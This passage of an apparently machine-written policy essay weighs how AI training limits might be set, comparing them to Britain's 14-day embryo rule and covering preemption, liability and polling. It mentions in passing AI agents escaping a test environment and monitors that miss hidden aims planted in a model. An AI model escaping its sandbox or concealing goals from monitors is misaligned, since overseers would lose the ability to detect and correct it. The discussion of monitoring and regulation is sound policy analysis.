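| Legitimate authority | The company shouldn't decide alone |

All eight principles allow the company to keep using the current model and to pay for research on better monitors. None gives the company a reason to train the new model and immediately let it run research on the next one.

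Weighing the burden against the danger conflicts with precaution over whether to train the model at all. Suppose a catastrophe would kill 10 million people, and waiting six months for a better monitor would cut its probability by a third but also delay new medicines, causing 2,000 deaths. The wait saves more lives than it loses if the original probability is above 0.06 per cent, or about one in 1,700. If the experts' estimates run from one in 10,000 to one in 20, the wait prevents between about 330 and 167,000 deaths from the catastrophe on average, so someone who weighs the burden against the danger can't tell whether it is justified. A supporter of precaution would wait anyway, since the harm might be permanent and uncertainty is no excuse for inaction.

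The European Commission dealt with this conflict in 2000, when it explained how it would apply the precautionary principle. It wrote that precautionary measures should be proportionate, based on an examination of the costs and benefits of acting and not acting, and open to review as evidence arrives. A government would then use precaution to decide whether it may act without proof, and proportionality to help choose the measure. Under this approach, a six-month wait would be better than an indefinite ban if it gave researchers enough time, and training on isolated computers would be better still if the isolation were reliable. OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment in July, so the company would need good evidence that its isolation for training was stronger than that. If only a severe measure would work, the conflict remains, and somebody has to decide how much weight to give the worst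 estimates.

Clarity and revision also conflict. Suppose a regulator forbids models with a log-perplexity below 0.70 and promises to review the number every year. A company at 0.71 might buy chips for its next model expecting the number to fall, then argue at the review that the chips would go to waste if it didn't. If the regulator fixed the number for ten years, companies could plan around it, but new methods would probably make it useless long before then.

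### The 14-day rule for human embryos

British lawmakers faced a similar choice in the 1980s. The first baby conceived outside the body was born in 1978, and scientists wanted to study human embryos. In 1984, a government-appointed committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock recommended making it a crime to keep a human embryo alive in the laboratory for more than 14 days after fertilisation.

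The number had some basis in biology. At about day 15 the primitive streak appears, a band of cells that marks where the body will form, and soon afterwards the embryo can no longer split into twins. But doctors and scientists had proposed other limits for respectable reasons too. The Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists suggested 17 days, when the nervous system begins to develop. The committee accepted that development is continuous and that no single stage stands out on biological grounds alone, but it thought a precise decision was necessary "in order to allay public anxiety". A limit in days had the advantage that anyone could count them, whereas scientists could argue about an embryo's stage of development.

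The 14-day rule was a compromise that allowed embryo research but let people who thought it was wrong see where it would stop. Three of the 16 committee members wanted no embryo research, and in 1985 a bill to ban it won a large majority in an early vote in the House of Commons, though it never became law. While Parliament argued, medical bodies ran a voluntary licensing system. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act of 1990 then made the limit law and created an agency to license each project. Scientists could study infertility, miscarriage, contraception and inherited disease within the 14 days. In 2001 Parliament added research into treatments for serious diseases, which opened the way for work on embryonic stem cells.

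For most of that time the limit had little effect on research, because scientists couldn't keep embryos alive for anything like two weeks. That changed in 2016, when teams in Cambridge and New York grew embryos for up to 13 days and ended the experiments because of the rule. In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research took longer experiments off its list of prohibited research and called for public discussion. In 2024 Britain's licensing agency backed an extension to 28 days, although only Parliament can change the law. Supporters of an extension hope to learn why many pregnancies fail in the third and fourth weeks. Opponents think scientists respected the limit only until they were able to exceed it.

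The precedent supports drawing a line before anyone can reach it, even if the exact place is partly arbitrary. It also suggests how a limit can be clear but still open to revision. The agency could license or refuse a project below the line, but moving the line required a public vote in Parliament, which made revision slower and hard to do quietly.

The comparison is imperfect. A day is the same length in every laboratory, while perplexity scores depend on the text and the tokenizer. Most people who object to research on a 15-day embryo do so for the embryo's sake, not because they fear it could harm them. They would consider a mistaken extension morally wrong, but Parliament could reverse it. The two limits could have a similar gap, however. Scientists have begun to build structures from stem cells that closely resemble embryos, and the 1990 Act does not clearly cover them. A developer could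 likewise stay above a perplexity limit and make its model more capable through reasoning.

### Who should decide

A company can act within days and knows more about its model than anyone else, but it has the most to gain from a lenient decision. In OpenAI's post of 30 November, Altman and Brockman write that they look at AI from commercial, national and human perspectives, but a company's directors are accountable mainly for the commercial one. A company also cannot bind its rivals, and Stanton reports that Amodei wrote that "the defection of one company" is enough to put the public at risk.

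An expert agency could set and revise technical numbers if it could hire enough people who understood them. Amodei would give the agency the power to stop training. In *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (2026), the newsletter writer Michael Parekh describes this power as close to a licence to train, and thinks it is the most far-reaching idea in the November essay. To guard against its abuse, the libertarian Cato Institute's *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* recommends a clear threshold for intervention and would make the government defend any shutdown before a judge. The institute accepts that this would slow the response to a real emergency. To limit that delay, a law could allow an immediate order that expired after, say, ten days unless a judge extended it.

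A legislature has the best claim to decide what risk the public should accept, and it can choose a far stricter rule than any agency. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). But legislatures are slow, and Congress needs a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override a presidential veto. Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Newsweek that the Trump administration would veto any regulation and that a bipartisan majority large enough to override it was unlikely. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thought some Republicans might cooperate because they had seen the consequences of inaction.

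Only an international body could represent everyone who bears the risk, but such bodies have little power over an unwilling member. The International Atomic Energy Agency can inspect nuclear sites and report a violation to the UN Security Council, but it can't force a country to stop.

Britain's embryo law suggests how to divide the work. A legislature could ban the training of any model that nobody can monitor, and an agency could decide what counts as monitoring, such as finding 95 per cent of planted aims. The company in the invented case would supply the evidence and could appeal to a court if the agency refused. An international body could compare test results and, later, confirm that other countries had similar rules. This would be slower than letting the company decide, but it would separate the question of how much danger is acceptable, on which voters have as much right to an opinion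 as engineers, from the measurement of monitors, which requires expertise that voters lack.

### A federal minimum or one national rule

In the United States, Congress would also have to decide whether a federal law should replace state laws (preemption). InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that Amodei wants federal law to set minimum requirements and leave states free to adopt stricter ones. Anthropic had earlier been more open to preemption. Sunil's *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations* (2026) reports that in June the company asked Congress not to block state rules without passing a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks.

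Supporters of a minimum argue that states can act while Congress hesitates, and can try different rules. In *A "patchwork" of AI laws is a feature, not a bug*, Weinberg thinks independent lawmakers working in parallel will cover more ground than a single regulator. At a debate described in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), Utah legislator Doug Fiefia objected to a bill that would block state rules for three years, which he called "a lifetime in AI." An earlier attempt to restrict state AI laws failed in the Senate in July 2025 (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

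Those who want one national rule reply that 50 sets of rules would be costly and sometimes contradictory. Londono (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, argues that a federal law would help consumers and industry only if it overrode state laws. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade association, said in the same debate that some states require websites to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they can use to do so. He fears that small businesses would leave the states where compliance was hardest.

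For frontier models, conflict between state laws is still mostly hypothetical. The laws in California, New York and Illinois all focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). A company can usually satisfy several reporting laws with much the same documents.

A limit on training is different because a company can't train a model for some states and not others. If Illinois forbade a training run and applied the ban to any developer with customers there, the company would have to obey everywhere or give up those customers. The strictest large state would in effect decide for the whole country, although most of the people affected couldn't vote there. This is a good argument for one national threshold on training, but a poor one for overriding state laws on deepfakes or fraud, because a company can follow different rules on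 those in different states.

Congress has made this kind of distinction before. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 stopped states from regulating airlines' "rates, routes, or services" but left most state aviation laws alone, including those on liability for damage, according to LawAI, a legal research group. Fiefia suggested a similar division for AI, in which the federal government would handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines. The danger is that Congress might override state limits on training and then set a weak federal limit or none. It could guard against this by making preemption take effect only when the federal threshold takes effect.

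### Liability after a company has followed the rules

Amodei would also leave tort law in place, so people harmed by an AI system could still sue its developer even if the developer had met every federal requirement. Dean Ball argues in Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted* that common law already applies to AI systems, whereas a federal statute protects many internet services from lawsuits.

In 1932 an American federal court held the owners of two tugboats responsible for barges that sank in a storm, because the tugs had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. No law required radios and few owners provided them, but the court decided that a careful owner would have done so. By the same reasoning, the company in the invented case could be liable for an accident even if an agency had let it train the model, because it knew that its monitor missed six hidden aims out of ten. If compliance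 were a complete defence, the company would have little reason to do more than the agency asked.

Liability can't replace a limit. A company worth $300 billion that causes $3 trillion in damage can pay for only a tenth of it, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to be careful about the worst accidents. Congress could require insurance for large training runs, but insurers would find the risk as hard to estimate as regulators do.

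### What public opinion can justify

American polls show wide support for regulation, although the wording of the questions matters.

| Survey of American adults | Choice offered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, August 2024, 5,410 people | Whether they worried more that the government would go too far in regulating AI or not far enough | 58% not far enough, 21% too far |
| Gallup, April and May 2025, 3,128 people | Keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, or develop it as quickly as possible even with fewer rules | 80% keep the rules, 9% as quickly as possible |
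| Future of Life Institute, September and October 2025, 2,000 people | Several policies on superhuman AI | 64% wanted it delayed until proven safe and controllable, or never built; 5% supported fast, unregulated development |

Gallup's question is the most useful here because it mentions a trade-off. But it combines AI safety with data security, so someone who cared only about private medical records could choose the first answer. Pew asked about regulation in general, not about limits on training. The institute campaigns for a ban, and its 64 per cent includes people who would accept superhuman AI after proof of safety as well as people who would never accept it. All three polls predate the July attack on Hugging Face.

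The midterm elections of November 2026 are more recent evidence. Parthasarathy took them as a sign that voters are "unhappy about AI", and Parekh notes that candidates for governor who promised tougher rules on data centres won in several states, including Texas, Ohio and Georgia. But the results are harder to interpret, because a voter can oppose a local data centre over its electricity use and have no opinion about superintelligence.

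This evidence is enough to reject the claim that a law slowing AI down would go against American public opinion. It can't show that AI is dangerous, and it can't help us choose between limits at a log-perplexity of 0.70 and 0.65. It also doesn't show how much delay people would accept, because no question mentioned a treatment arriving a year late. It covers only people in the United States.

Asking the public better questions would help. In 2023, British researchers had about 70 members of the public discuss the 14-day rule with scientists and ethicists over several sessions, and many of them supported reviewing the limit. A similar group could hear the invented company's case, including the monitor's results and the likely delay to new medicines, and discuss how many months of delay it would accept for a given reduction in risk. Seventy people wouldn't represent a country, but legislators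 would learn more from their reasons than from another poll on whether AI should be safe.
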